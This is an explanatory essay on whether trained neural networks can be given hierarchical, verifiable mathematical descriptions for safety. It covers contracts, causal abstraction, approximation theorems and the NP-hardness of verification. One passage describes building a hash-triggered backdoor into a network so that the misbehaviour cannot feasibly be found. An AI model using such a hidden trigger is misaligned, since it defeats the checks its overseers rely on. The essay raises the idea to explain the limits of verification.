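# Can neural networks be described hierarchically with classical mathematics, for safety purposes?

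## What a hierarchical description is and why safety engineers want one

A hierarchical description divides a system into parts, and those parts into smaller parts, and describes each one so that the descriptions combine into a description of the whole. In a flight controller, for example, sensors feed a filter, the filter feeds a control law, and the control law moves the rudder and elevators. An engineer who has equations for each of these parts can derive from them how the aircraft will respond to a gust. An operating-system kernel can also be described hierarchically, using logic rather than differential equations.

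Nobody designs the parts of an artificial neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and image classifiers. A training procedure called gradient descent adjusts millions or billions of numbers, step by step, until the network does well on a large set of examples. The result often works very well, even though nobody decided how it should work. Whether such a network still has a hierarchical description in ordinary mathematics is an open question. It matters for safety because tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, while a mathematical description can support a claim about every input in some set.

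Such a description may not exist. *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*, a forum essay in favour of building such a theory, concedes that physics may have succeeded because nature is amenable to mathematics in a way that a large trained network is not. Its author was unsure how big a problem this is.

### Control systems and contracts

Control engineers describe a part by its state, the list of numbers that, together with the inputs still to come, fixes what the part will do. A state equation gives the next state from the present one. Take a block whose state is a single number $x$ and whose input is $u$:

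$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + u_t$$

A block diagram shows each equation as a box and each signal as an arrow from one box to another. For example, one box might keep half of its stored value at each step and add its input. The boxes affect each other only through the arrows, so an engineer can study one box at a time.

Nobody can solve the equations of most nonlinear systems, but in 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to show that a system settles down without solving them. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity that is positive everywhere except at the resting point and decreases along every trajectory. If a system has one, it is stable. For the block above with its input switched off, $V(x) = x^2$ is a Lyapunov function, because each step halves $x$ and so cuts $V$ to a quarter, whatever the starting point.

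Suppose the block, which we call A, starts at zero with its input switched on. If the input never exceeds 1 in size, the state never exceeds 2, because $0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 2$. Engineers call a statement of this form a contract, meaning that if a part's inputs satisfy an assumption, its outputs satisfy a guarantee. Suppose a second block, B, divides its input by four. Its contract is that inputs of size at most 2 give outputs of size at most 0.5. If A feeds into B, A's guarantee is B's assumption, so every input of size at most 1 gives a final output of size at most 0.5. We can draw this conclusion without knowing that A leaks or that B divides. It would still hold if another team replaced B with a lookup table that met the same contract.

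If B's contract had covered only inputs up to 1.5, the two contracts together would have guaranteed nothing about the chain, even though the chain itself would be just as safe. Loops need more care than chains. If B's output is fed back into A's input and added to an outside signal of size at most 0.5, A's assumption depends on B's guarantee, which depends on A's. This circularity can be resolved by reasoning one time step at a time. A starts at zero, so the first input is within bounds, and the bound at each step implies the bound at the next. Direct calculation gives the same bound. The whole loop obeys $x_{t+1} = 0.75\,x_t + r_t$, where $r$ is the outside signal, so if $|x_t| \le 2$, then $|x_{t+1}| \le 0.75 \times 2 + 0.5 = 2$.

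### The same idea in software

Programmers divide a program into modules, pieces that other code uses through a declared interface without looking inside. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces the logic for reasoning about such pieces to Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* set out axioms and rules of inference for proving properties of programs. The basic statement has a precondition $P$, a program $Q$ and a postcondition $R$, and it means that if $P$ holds before $Q$ starts, $R$ holds when $Q$ finishes. Under one of the rules, if the postcondition of the first program is the precondition of the second, running them in sequence leads from the first precondition to the last postcondition. This is the same chain as in the example of A and B, with logical formulas in place of sizes. Because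 the basic statement only covers what holds when $Q$ finishes, a program that runs forever satisfies any postcondition, and termination needs a separate proof.

The annual Competition on Software Verification gives a fair picture of how far fully automatic verification has come in practice. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report on 61 verifiers for C and 36,402 tasks. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The C tasks involved six specifications: a given function is unreachable, memory accesses are safe, the program frees its memory before it ends, signed integers never overflow, parallel threads do not race for the same data, and the program terminates. Each run had 15 minutes of processor time.

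Results varied a good deal by property. On integer overflow, the winner solved 6,700 of 8,218 tasks without a wrong answer. On reachability, the best tool, CPAchecker, solved 8,053 of 14,375, or 56 per cent. In the category that draws on real software, such as Linux drivers and an Intel security module, the winner solved 1,920 of 4,394. The overall winner on points, UAutomizer, solved 16,550 tasks, raised 7 false alarms and gave 3 wrong proofs. The wrong proofs are serious despite being few. Engineers call a verifier sound if it never reports a false property as proven, and the competition gives soundness priority in its scoring, which awards 2 points for a correct proof and deducts 32 for a wrong one.

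In many categories, a tool must also produce a witness, a record of its reasoning that a second program can check. The newest witness format can include function contracts, but Beyer and Strejček note that the 2026 competition did not yet support them because of a lack of tools. Verifying ordinary software is therefore also an unsolved problem. But ordinary software has two advantages over neural networks, since programmers deliberately divide it into functions and the six specifications make sense for almost any C program, whatever its purpose.

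### Near-decomposability

Contracts are useful only where the interactions between parts are weak compared with those inside them. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*, lists near decomposability, complexity, hierarchy and modularity as four notions that the paper combines.

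Four water tanks illustrate why a hierarchical description is useful. Wide pipes join the tanks in two pairs, and a thin pipe joins the pairs. Over a minute, the levels within each pair even out almost as if the other pair did not exist, so a short-run description can treat each pair separately. Over a day, the two pairs drift towards a common level. By then each pair's average level is enough to predict what happens, so a long-run description can ignore differences within a pair. Both descriptions are slightly wrong, but they are much simpler than four coupled equations.

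A system may not be like this. Simon defines a complex system as one whose many parts interact in a "nonsimple way", so that the whole is more than the sum of the parts in a practical sense (quoted in *Complex systems* (2011), a post on a philosophy-of-social-science blog). *Simon on complexity* (2013), a later post on the same blog, adds that non-linearity is a problem for near-decomposability. A weak signal across a boundary has a weak effect at each step when the equations are linear, but when they are nonlinear a small signal can flip a switch, and neural networks consist very largely of switches.

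### What is inside a neural network

The simplest kind of network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), adds a constant to each result, and applies a nonlinear function to each sum. The most common textbook choice for this function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number a layer outputs belongs to one neuron, and engineers call these numbers activations.

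Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a network small enough to read. Two positive numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ enter, and three neurons compute

$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad y_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2).$$

The output is half the sum of the three neurons' values. For inputs 3 and 5, the neurons hold 0, 2 and 8, so the output is 5. For any two positive inputs, the output is the larger one.

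Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each. Each layer adds to this vector rather than overwriting it, so that $x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Some layers work on each token separately, much like the layers above. Attention layers carry information between tokens. For each token, they compute a score against the tokens before it, turn the scores into weights that sum to 1, and add in a weighted average of vectors computed from those earlier tokens. The weights depend on the text, so the connections between tokens change with every input. Each layer can read whatever any earlier layer has added, which makes the residual stream close to the opposite of a thin pipe.

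Given its weights, a neural network is an exact mathematical formula with one part per layer. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that, in an obvious sense, researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. Hoare opened his 1969 paper with a similar claim about programs. As quoted in Tušil's *A few notes on Tony Hoare's 1969 paper*, he wrote that all the properties of a program follow "in principle" from its text by deduction. For networks, the difficulty is carrying out that deduction in practice.

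One difficulty is the number of cases. Each ReLU is either on or off, and for a fixed on/off pattern the network is a linear function. Even a tiny network with a hundred ReLUs has up to $2^{100}$ patterns, about $10^{30}$.

Contracts should avoid this enumeration. To try them on the three-neuron network, let both inputs lie between 1 and 2. Then $y_1$ and $y_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, and $y_3$ lies between 2 and 4, so half the sum lies between 1 and 3. The contracts are correct and combine as they should, but the true upper limit is 2. They allow for $y_1 = 1$, $y_2 = 1$ and $y_3 = 4$ all at once, which no input can produce, because each neuron's contract ignores the values of the other neurons. In a deep network, such slack can build up from layer to layer until the bound is useless. ("Machine-checked proofs about a network's inputs and outputs" covers better algorithms.) Individual neurons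 were the wrong parts to divide this network into. The description "output the larger of the two inputs" gives the limit of 2 at once, since the output is always one of the inputs.

Safety requirements also use terms that are not labeled in a model's weights. A hospital might want a guarantee that a model never recommends a lethal dose, but no weight is marked "lethal" or "dose".

### Features, superposition and circuits

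Researchers who look for better parts usually start from features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. That direction need not line up with a single neuron. In another small example from Geiger and colleagues, a model stores two yes-or-no facts in two variables, but on axes tilted by 20 degrees, so each variable holds a mixture of both facts. The variables look muddled when inspected one by one, but rotating the axes back recovers both facts perfectly.

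Superposition is a worse case. The network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) illustrates this with three concepts in a two-dimensional space. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so no rotation can give each concept its own axis. Suppose the directions are 120 degrees apart and we read each feature by projecting onto its direction. With one feature active at strength 1, that feature reads 1 and the other two read −0.5, which a ReLU can set to zero. With two active, each of those two reads 0.5 instead of 1. With all three active, the vectors cancel and the activations are the same as when none is active.

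If features are rarely active together, this is an efficient way to store many of them, and the average error is small. But a contract is a guarantee, so it has to cover even the rare input on which all three features are present, and a person who wants to cause a failure will look for that input. The section "Features and circuits observed in large language models" covers sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to separate such features.

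A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections hypothesised to carry out a particular behaviour. The hypothesis can be false even when the circuit diagram looks plausible. In the three-neuron network, $y_1$ and $y_2$ with their connections form a circuit that compares the two inputs.

### Four tests for a useful description

Safety asks for more than a description that a reader finds illuminating. Four tests separate the useful ones from the rest:

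1. It comes with a bound on its error, a number that the gap between description and network does not exceed for any input in a stated set.
2. Its parts combine, so that what holds of the parts yields something that holds of the whole.
3. It is much smaller than the network.
4. Its terms connect to a specification that somebody cares about.

The exact formula trivially passes the first two tests, since its error is zero and its layers compose, but it fails the third and fourth. The description "This model is honest" does well on the third and fourth but has no error bound and no parts. Most work on trained networks falls between these two descriptions.

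The first two tests interact, because small errors in the parts are evidence of a small error in the whole only if we know something about how the parts amplify errors. Suppose a description of block A is off by at most 0.1. If block B divides its input by four, it shrinks that error to at most 0.025, and if B's own description adds up to 0.02, the total is at most 0.045. But if each block instead multiplied incoming errors by 1.5, forty blocks would multiply the initial error by about eleven million.

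Networks differ most from C programs on the fourth test, because the failures people want to rule out in a network concern what its outputs mean. A network with a fixed number of layers always terminates, and nobody worries that it might dereference a bad pointer. A description has to cover the meaning of the outputs before a proof about it is worth having.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the most developed account of when a small algorithm truly describes a large network. It requires that changing a variable in the algorithm have the same effect as making the matching change inside the network. Matching outputs is not enough, because two quite different procedures can agree on every input.

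Geiger and colleagues define it through an alignment. Each variable of the high-level model $H$ gets its own group of neurons in the network $L$, some neurons may belong to no group, and a map $\tau$ translates the neurons' values into values of the variables. Write $i$ for an intervention that fixes some neurons, and $\omega(i)$ for its counterpart in $H$. Then $H$ is an abstraction of $L$ if, for every $i$ that has a counterpart,

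$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)}),$$

where Solve stands for the values that all variables take once the model has run. One can change the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the change and run the algorithm. The two routes must end in the same place. The authors trace the idea back at least to a paper of 1994 by Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon, the same Simon.

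*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $S = a + b$, stores the result in a particular group of neurons, and then adds $c$. To test this, researchers run the network on (4, 5, 0) and record the activations of that group, which should encode 9. They then run it on (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, but replace the group's activations with the recorded ones. If the hypothesis is right, the output is 9 + 3 = 12, which neither run would give by itself. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention.

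Under other hypotheses, the output can be different. If the neurons hold only $a$, the output is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If they play no part in the sum, the output stays at 6. It is also 6 if they hold $b + c$, because the network then adds 1 and 5. We cannot distinguish the last two cases with a single swap, so we need many swaps, with different numbers, to support a claim about what a group of neurons does.

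For toy problems one can try every swap. Geiger and colleagues work through a task called hierarchical equality, which is to decide whether two pairs of shapes are both equal or both unequal. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, and so 6,561 ways to choose one input to run and another to borrow activations from. Nobody can enumerate the inputs to a language model, so researchers instead report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of the swaps tried on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this share as its measure of faithfulness and notes that the theory does not settle which interventions to evaluate. A score of 98 per cent is therefore an average over the swaps the researchers chose, not a bound, and it does not pass the first test. Geiger and colleagues cite an earlier,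 stricter version of approximate abstraction that uses the largest discrepancy over all interventions instead of an average, but that maximum is hard to compute for a real network.

Finding the alignment is also a search problem. Early work compared groups of neurons by brute force. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) replaced this with gradient descent over rotations of the activations, which also works with tilted axes like those above. The method reached 100 per cent accuracy for variables including one that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses the same method to study how Llama, Meta's family of language models, does arithmetic.

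An abstraction can also be built step by step. For the network that finds the larger of two numbers, Geiger and colleagues first drop $y_3$ and connect its inputs directly to the output. They then merge $y_1$ and $y_2$ into one variable, and finally reduce that variable's values to yes or no, depending on whether $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$. This leaves the rule "if yes, output $x_1$, otherwise $x_2$". They prove that any alignment breaks down into these three operations. Abstract interpretation, a standard technique in software verification, replaces exact values with coarser ones such as intervals. Geiger and colleagues show that it is a special case of causal abstraction. The interval calculation for the three neurons is an example of abstract interpretation, and some of the tools in the software competition also use it.

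Recent work restates the theory in category theory, the mathematics of how processes compose. Englberger and Dhami show that, in their version, an abstraction of an abstraction is also an abstraction of the original, a property that any description with several levels needs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stronger relation that matches each mechanism of the high-level model with its own piece of the low-level one. This is closer to an engineer's block diagram, but the paper leaves open how often the relation holds in typical examples.

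## Theorems on when a short description exists, what it costs to find and whether it is unique

The network that outputs the larger of two numbers has a one-line description because its designers chose the weights to match it, but a trained network doesn't come with one. Whether a short description exists depends first on the function the network computes. Approximation theory has results on how many neurons a network needs to come within a given distance of a target function.

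### Functions built from small parts

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, compared two classes of target function with $d$ inputs. Functions in the first class only have to be smooth, meaning that their partial derivatives exist up to order $m$ and stay below a fixed size. Functions in the second class are also binary trees of smaller smooth functions with two inputs each. With eight inputs, such a function has the form

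$$f = h_7\big(h_5(h_1(x_1,x_2),\,h_2(x_3,x_4)),\;h_6(h_3(x_5,x_6),\,h_4(x_7,x_8))\big).$$

A shallow network, which has a single hidden layer, needs about $\varepsilon^{-d/m}$ neurons to approximate any function in the first class to within $\varepsilon$ at every point of a cube. No reasonable method does better for that class. For the second class, a deep network wired like the tree needs only about $(d-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/m}$ neurons. With $d = 8$, $m = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these formulas give $10^8$ neurons for the shallow network and $7 \times 100 = 700$ for the deep one.

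The proof approximates each $h$ with a small network and composes these networks. Each $h$ has only two inputs, so about $\varepsilon^{-2/m}$ neurons are enough to approximate it to within $\varepsilon$, and the tree contains $d-1$ such functions. The smoothness condition also stops each $h$ from amplifying errors in its inputs, so errors only add up from one level to the next. Our tree has three levels, so parts that are each accurate to 0.1 could give a total error of 0.3. To guarantee a total error of at most 0.1, we need parts accurate to 0.033, which takes about 900 neurons each, or 6,300 in all. The formula omits constant factors such as this ninefold increase, so 700 is only a rough estimate.

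The gap also depends on the task. With $m = 4$ the two formulas give 100 and about 22, because very smooth functions are easy for shallow networks too. Some trees don't need a deep network. The sum of eight numbers, for example, is a binary tree of additions, but a shallow network computes it exactly with two ReLUs. Poggio and colleagues cite a proof by Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir that for some other functions the gap grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

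Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a structure close to a binary tree is nearly universal. They call a function compositionally sparse if it is a composition of parts that each depend on at most a fixed small number of variables, and the number of parts grows no faster than a polynomial in $d$. They prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has this property. The proof uses a textbook construction to turn the program into a circuit of logic gates, then splits any gate with many inputs into a tree of two-input gates. For instance, an AND of twelve inputs becomes eleven ANDs of two inputs. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), a note that lists the language model GPT-5 as co-author, gives a version of this result for numbers of fixed precision. It then replaces each gate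 with a tiny neural network, which yields a deep network that computes the same function.

The theorem settles the question of existence only in a weak sense. A trained network is itself a program that runs in polynomial time, so the theorem applies to it, but it applies equally to a network with random weights. The parts of the resulting description are logic gates. Multiplying two 16-bit whole numbers by the schoolbook method takes about 1,400 two-input gates, so if a model uses each of a billion weights in one such multiplication, the description has more than a trillion parts. The description is exact and its parts combine, but it is far larger than the network and none of its terms mean anything to a safety engineer. The definition also concerns families of functions in which $d$ grows, so the condition "polynomially many" does not exclude any single network of fixed size.

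The theorem is nontrivial for the families. There are $2^{2^d}$ yes-or-no functions of $d$ bits and far fewer small circuits, so most functions, unlike the tasks people can program, are not compositionally sparse.

Some systems split into parts much larger and more meaningful than gates. Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, study this for transducers, machines that turn a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs. A transducer has a hidden memory. At each step, the memory and the input determine the probabilities of the output and of the next memory state:

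$$T^{(y|x)}_{r \to r'} = \Pr(Y_t = y,\ R_{t+1} = r' \mid X_t = x,\ R_t = r).$$

Joining two transducers multiplies their kernels and the sizes of their memories. In an example from the paper, separate transducers track the horizontal and vertical position of an agent moving around a grid. On a 100-by-100 grid, each tracker has 100 memory states and the joint machine has 10,000. If a wind blew sideways in the top row only, the horizontal tracker would also have to read the vertical tracker's output, which the framework allows.

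Boyd and colleagues work in the opposite direction, factoring one large transducer into a sparse network of smaller ones. To do this, they define a measure called intransducibility, which detects when a set of variables cannot come from any transducer that respects the order of time. A second measure serves a similar purpose when only the inputs and outputs are visible. This approach is closer to an engineer's block diagram than the theorem about gates is, because a system can fail the criterion. But the results cover only networks without feedback and mainly concern models of an agent's environment. Applying them to the weights of a trained model would first require a transducer that describes the model.

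### Whether training finds the hierarchy

Even when the task has a hierarchy, the trained weights need not show it. Poggio and colleagues require only that the network's wiring contain the task's tree, and the remaining connections can cancel out. For example, two neurons with identical inputs and opposite output weights contribute nothing, but their connections still appear in the table of weights. In a simple transformer, one can also rotate everything the layers write into the residual stream and undo the rotation wherever a layer reads from it, which makes the weights look completely different without changing the outputs.

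The approximation theorems also don't establish whether training by gradient descent will find a suitable network, only how small one can be. Danhofer and colleagues report that Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in 1986 that if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time method can learn every small circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to invert, and much of cryptography relies on them.

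Parities may be much harder to learn than to describe. Suppose the answer is yes when an odd number of ten particular bits, out of a thousand, are 1. Nine two-input gates compute this exactly. But there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten bits from a thousand, and if a few of the training labels are wrong, the learner cannot find the right ten just by solving equations. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (2026) lists noisy sparse parities among the problems that researchers conjecture are easy to represent but hard to learn.

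Other tasks can be learned in steps. In a staircase function such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, each term multiplies the previous one by one new variable, so a network that has learned the first term can build on it to learn the second. Danhofer and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent, applied layer by layer in a specialised network, learns such functions in polynomial time. They also argue that examples of the intermediate results make learning feasible, and that ordinary text contains many such examples.

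The random hierarchy model lets researchers study this in a task whose hierarchy they know completely. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) generate each input from its label, much as a grammar generates a sentence. They replace the label with a group of $s$ high-level symbols, replace each of those with a group of $s$ lower-level symbols, and so on for $L$ levels, which gives an input of length $d = s^L$. At each step they choose among $m$ interchangeable groups, called synonyms, and no two symbols share a group. They pick the rules at random and train a network to recover the label.

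With $n_c$ labels, there are $n_c\,m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$ possible inputs. The authors found that two-layer networks needed a fixed share of all of them, while networks with more than $L$ layers needed only about

$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L.$$

In one setting, with eight labels, eight synonyms, three levels and groups of two, there are 16.8 million possible inputs and the formula gives 4,096 training examples. Depth alone was not enough, because deep networks also needed exponentially many examples in a training regime where their internal features barely change.

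Cagnetta and colleagues then replaced groups in the input with synonyms and measured how much each layer's activations changed, relative to the change between two unrelated inputs. Once a network had trained on enough data, swapping synonyms at level $l$ barely changed the activations from layer $l+1$ onwards, so the layers mirrored the levels of the task. This is among the best evidence that a hierarchy can pass from data into a network, but the measure is an average over inputs, so a layer could still treat some rare synonyms quite differently.

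Their explanation is that, for any given label, synonyms occur equally often, so a learner can identify them by counting once it has enough examples for the true frequencies to stand out from the noise. They calculate that this takes about $n_c\,m^L$ examples, which matches the number at which the networks begin to succeed. They also tested the explanation by choosing rules that keep the hierarchical structure but remove the correlations between synonyms and labels, so that partial results give no clue to the hierarchy. Deep convolutional networks then performed close to chance, in some cases after training on over 90 per cent of all possible inputs, although their architecture matched the hierarchy exactly.

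*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that, under mild conditions on the rules, a wide enough convolutional network with $L$ layers learns the task from about $m^L$ examples. The proof trains one layer at a time, with patches that match the known group size, whereas engineers normally train all layers together and do not know the shape of the hierarchy. Each layer learns a usable stand-in for the rules, not the rules themselves. Ren and colleagues note that exact recovery is impossible in general without seeing the intermediate symbols.

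Transformers seem to behave similarly. *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (2025) reports that transformers trained on data from the random hierarchy model acquire compositional skills through a structured internal organisation. But real text does not come from a regular tree of fixed depth with random rules. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis that uses the model extensively, lists both the fixed tree and the random rules as simplifications. It also says that explaining how deep networks build representations at several scales is a critical open problem.

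### The cost of checking and searching

Even if a network has a useful hierarchy, or a property worth proving, someone still has to find the description or the proof. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one.

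The problem is to decide whether any input in a given set produces a forbidden output. A list of which ReLUs are on and which are off can serve as a certificate. Once the list is fixed, linear programming, which is standard and fast, either finds a bad input or shows that the list allows none. The problem is hard because there are so many possible lists. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in earlier proofs of NP-completeness, including the one by Katz and colleagues, but saw no reason to doubt the result. They gave a new argument based on such lists and showed that the problem remains hard for networks with just one layer.

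To show that verification is hard, we translate a problem already known to be hard into a network. Take 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$". Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For this clause add a penalty

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(r - p - q),$$

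which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. An input could also sit between the two values, so for each variable add $p - \mathrm{ReLU}(2p - 1)$, which is the distance from $p$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. Call the sum of all the penalties $F$.

If the formula has a solution, $F$ is 0 there. If it has none, $F$ is at least 1 everywhere, which can be shown by rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1. Some clause is then false and adds 1 to $F$. Moving its three variables back to their original values lowers that clause's term by at most the amount their distance penalties add, so $F$ is still at least 1. A method that always decided quickly whether $F$ ever falls below 1 could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. The network needs only one layer of ReLUs, and its weights are small whole numbers.

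The same construction also shows that if every network that meets its specification had a reasonably short description from which a computer could quickly confirm this, then every formula without a solution would have a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists believe this is false. If they are right, some safe networks have no short proof of safety, hierarchical or otherwise.

All of this concerns the worst case. We built the bad networks by hand out of logical formulas, and nothing says that training produces networks like them. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each has 300 ReLUs, and so up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ on/off patterns. Reluplex nevertheless proved several properties, for example that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other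 aircraft is far enough away. Many of the ReLUs turned out not to matter for the search. (The next section covers how verifiers have improved since.)

The hardness result still matters, because we should expect hard cases when somebody may have hidden something in a network. Using Poggio's gate-by-gate construction, a developer could build a cryptographic hash into a network and make the network misbehave only when the hash of its input equals a chosen value. Finding an input that triggers the misbehavior would mean inverting the hash. For networks that nobody has tampered with, whether verification is tractable is an empirical question, and the answer may change as networks grow.

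Finding circuits is hard for a similar reason. We call a circuit faithful if deleting everything outside it leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. Suppose we add one neuron to the network above, so that it outputs $G = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - F)$. Then $G$ is zero everywhere if the formula has no solution, and 1 at any solution. The empty circuit, in which every component is deleted, outputs zero, so it is faithful exactly when the formula has no solution. Deciding whether even the empty circuit is faithful is therefore as hard as deciding whether a formula has no solution. Finding the smallest faithful circuit is at least as hard, because we could then check whether it was empty.

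Researchers usually check circuits on a finite list of inputs, which is easy because they can run the network on each one. But choosing a circuit's components is still hard, even for a single input. Suppose each neuron in the last hidden layer adds some whole number, positive or negative, to the output. Deleting a group of neurons leaves the output unchanged if their numbers sum to zero, and deciding whether a list of whole numbers contains such a group is another NP-complete problem.

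The obvious shortcut is to delete components one at a time until every further deletion changes the output. This takes little compute, but it can stop too early. If three neurons contribute 6, 5 and −5, deleting any one of them changes the output, but deleting the last two together does not. A circuit may therefore pass the test "no component is removable" even though two thirds of its components could be removed together. "Formal checks of circuits and replacement networks" covers what verifiers can certify about minimal circuits.

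### One network, several descriptions

Even if a search finds a description, others may fit equally well. Danhofer and colleagues point out that one function can have many sparse decompositions and that nobody knows which of them a network will learn. For example, 135,135 different binary trees compute the sum of eight numbers, each grouping the numbers differently, and all of them give the right total.

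Looking inside the network removes some of this freedom, but not all. Consider a network with two input bits that should output 1 when they differ. It computes

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

and outputs $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A - B)$. Both $A$ and $B$ equal 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. $A$ compares the bits, while $B$ counts the ones and subtracts 2 if there are two of them. If we delete all of $B$, the network still answers correctly on all four inputs, and it does so equally well if we delete $A$. We have two circuits with no hidden neuron in common apart from the one at the output. They are the same size, both are perfectly faithful, and they tell different stories about how the network works.

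An engineer who found only $A$ might delete it to remove the behaviour and find that nothing had changed. An interchange intervention shows that $A$ does not carry the answer alone. We run the network on (1, 0) but give the neurons of $A$ their values from (0, 0). If $A$ alone carried the answer, the output would drop to 0. It stays at 1 because $B$ keeps its values from (1, 0).

Causal abstraction builds on such interventions, but whether it singles out the right algorithm depends on which maps between activations and variables are allowed. For example, a simpler network copies the two bits into neurons $r_1$ and $r_2$ and then outputs $|r_1 - r_2|$. In a rival description, this layer instead holds $z$, which is 1 when both bits are 1, and $w$, which is 1 when at least one bit is 1, and the output is 1 when $z$ and $w$ differ. This description gives the right output on all four inputs, even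 though the network computes neither $z$ nor $w$.

To test the rival, we run the network on (0, 0) but set $z$ to its value on (1, 1). The rival now has $z = 1$ and $w = 0$, and predicts an output of 1. No real input gives this combination, so a map with no restrictions can assign it to any unused pair of activations, such as (7, 8). When we insert those values, the network computes $|7 - 8| = 1$, which matches the prediction. Infinitely many pairs differ by 0 or by 1, so the map can assign every such combination to an unused pair that gives the predicted output, and the rival passes every possible swap.

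The same argument works for any algorithm that agrees with the network's outputs, provided that the layer maps different inputs to different activations and that the later layers produce each output from infinitely many activations. So if the maps are unrestricted, a perfect causal abstraction score shows little more than that the algorithm and the network agree on their outputs, which we could check without looking inside the network.

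Restricting the maps, for example to rotations or other linear maps, rules out some rivals. Under a linear map, $z$ in the example would have to be a weighted sum of $r_1$ and $r_2$ plus a constant. But $z$ is 0 at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), which forces both weights and the constant to be zero. The rival therefore fails, because the map gives 0 at (1, 1), where $z$ should be 1.

The restriction rules out much less in wide layers. If a layer has 4,096 neurons and we test on 1,000 inputs whose activations are linearly independent, a linear function can fit any labels, including random ones. Testing on fresh inputs exposes this overfitting, so it is mainly a practical problem.

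Fresh inputs do not help with the next difficulty. Suppose a layer holds three numbers: $c$ and $p$, which both carry the same input bit $b$, and $q$, which is always 0. The output is $c + 2q$, so nothing reads $p$. The network plainly uses $c$. But suppose we hypothesise that the bit lives along the direction halfway between $p$ and $q$, and swap in the value along that direction from a run with bit $b'$. This adds $(b' - b)/2$ to both $p$ and $q$, and the output becomes

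$$b + 2 \cdot \frac{b' - b}{2} = b'.$$

Every swap along this direction succeeds on every input, although the direction plays no part in the network's normal operation. The true location, $c$, also scores 100 per cent. Even a map as simple as a projection onto a single direction therefore allows two incompatible answers. Requiring interventions to produce only activations that occur in ordinary runs would rule out the false answer, because $q$ is never ½ in those runs. But it would also rule out many informative swaps, because mixing two runs is meant to create states that neither would reach alone.

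Restricted maps can also miss real structure. In the previous section, three concepts were packed into a plane. Telling them apart takes a ReLU, and no linear map from the plane gives each concept its own independent coordinate. Choosing a class of maps therefore assumes something about how networks store information. That assumption may well be a good one, but it has to come from outside the test.

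How much non-uniqueness matters depends on what the description is for. In a safety proof, if two descriptions each have an error bound and each implies the specification, an engineer can use either. The contract for block B, for example, held whether B divided its input or looked the answer up in a table. Non-uniqueness does harm when a description has no error bound and someone relies on it to predict behaviour on new inputs or to decide which part of the network to edit.

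### Stable networks that training does not find

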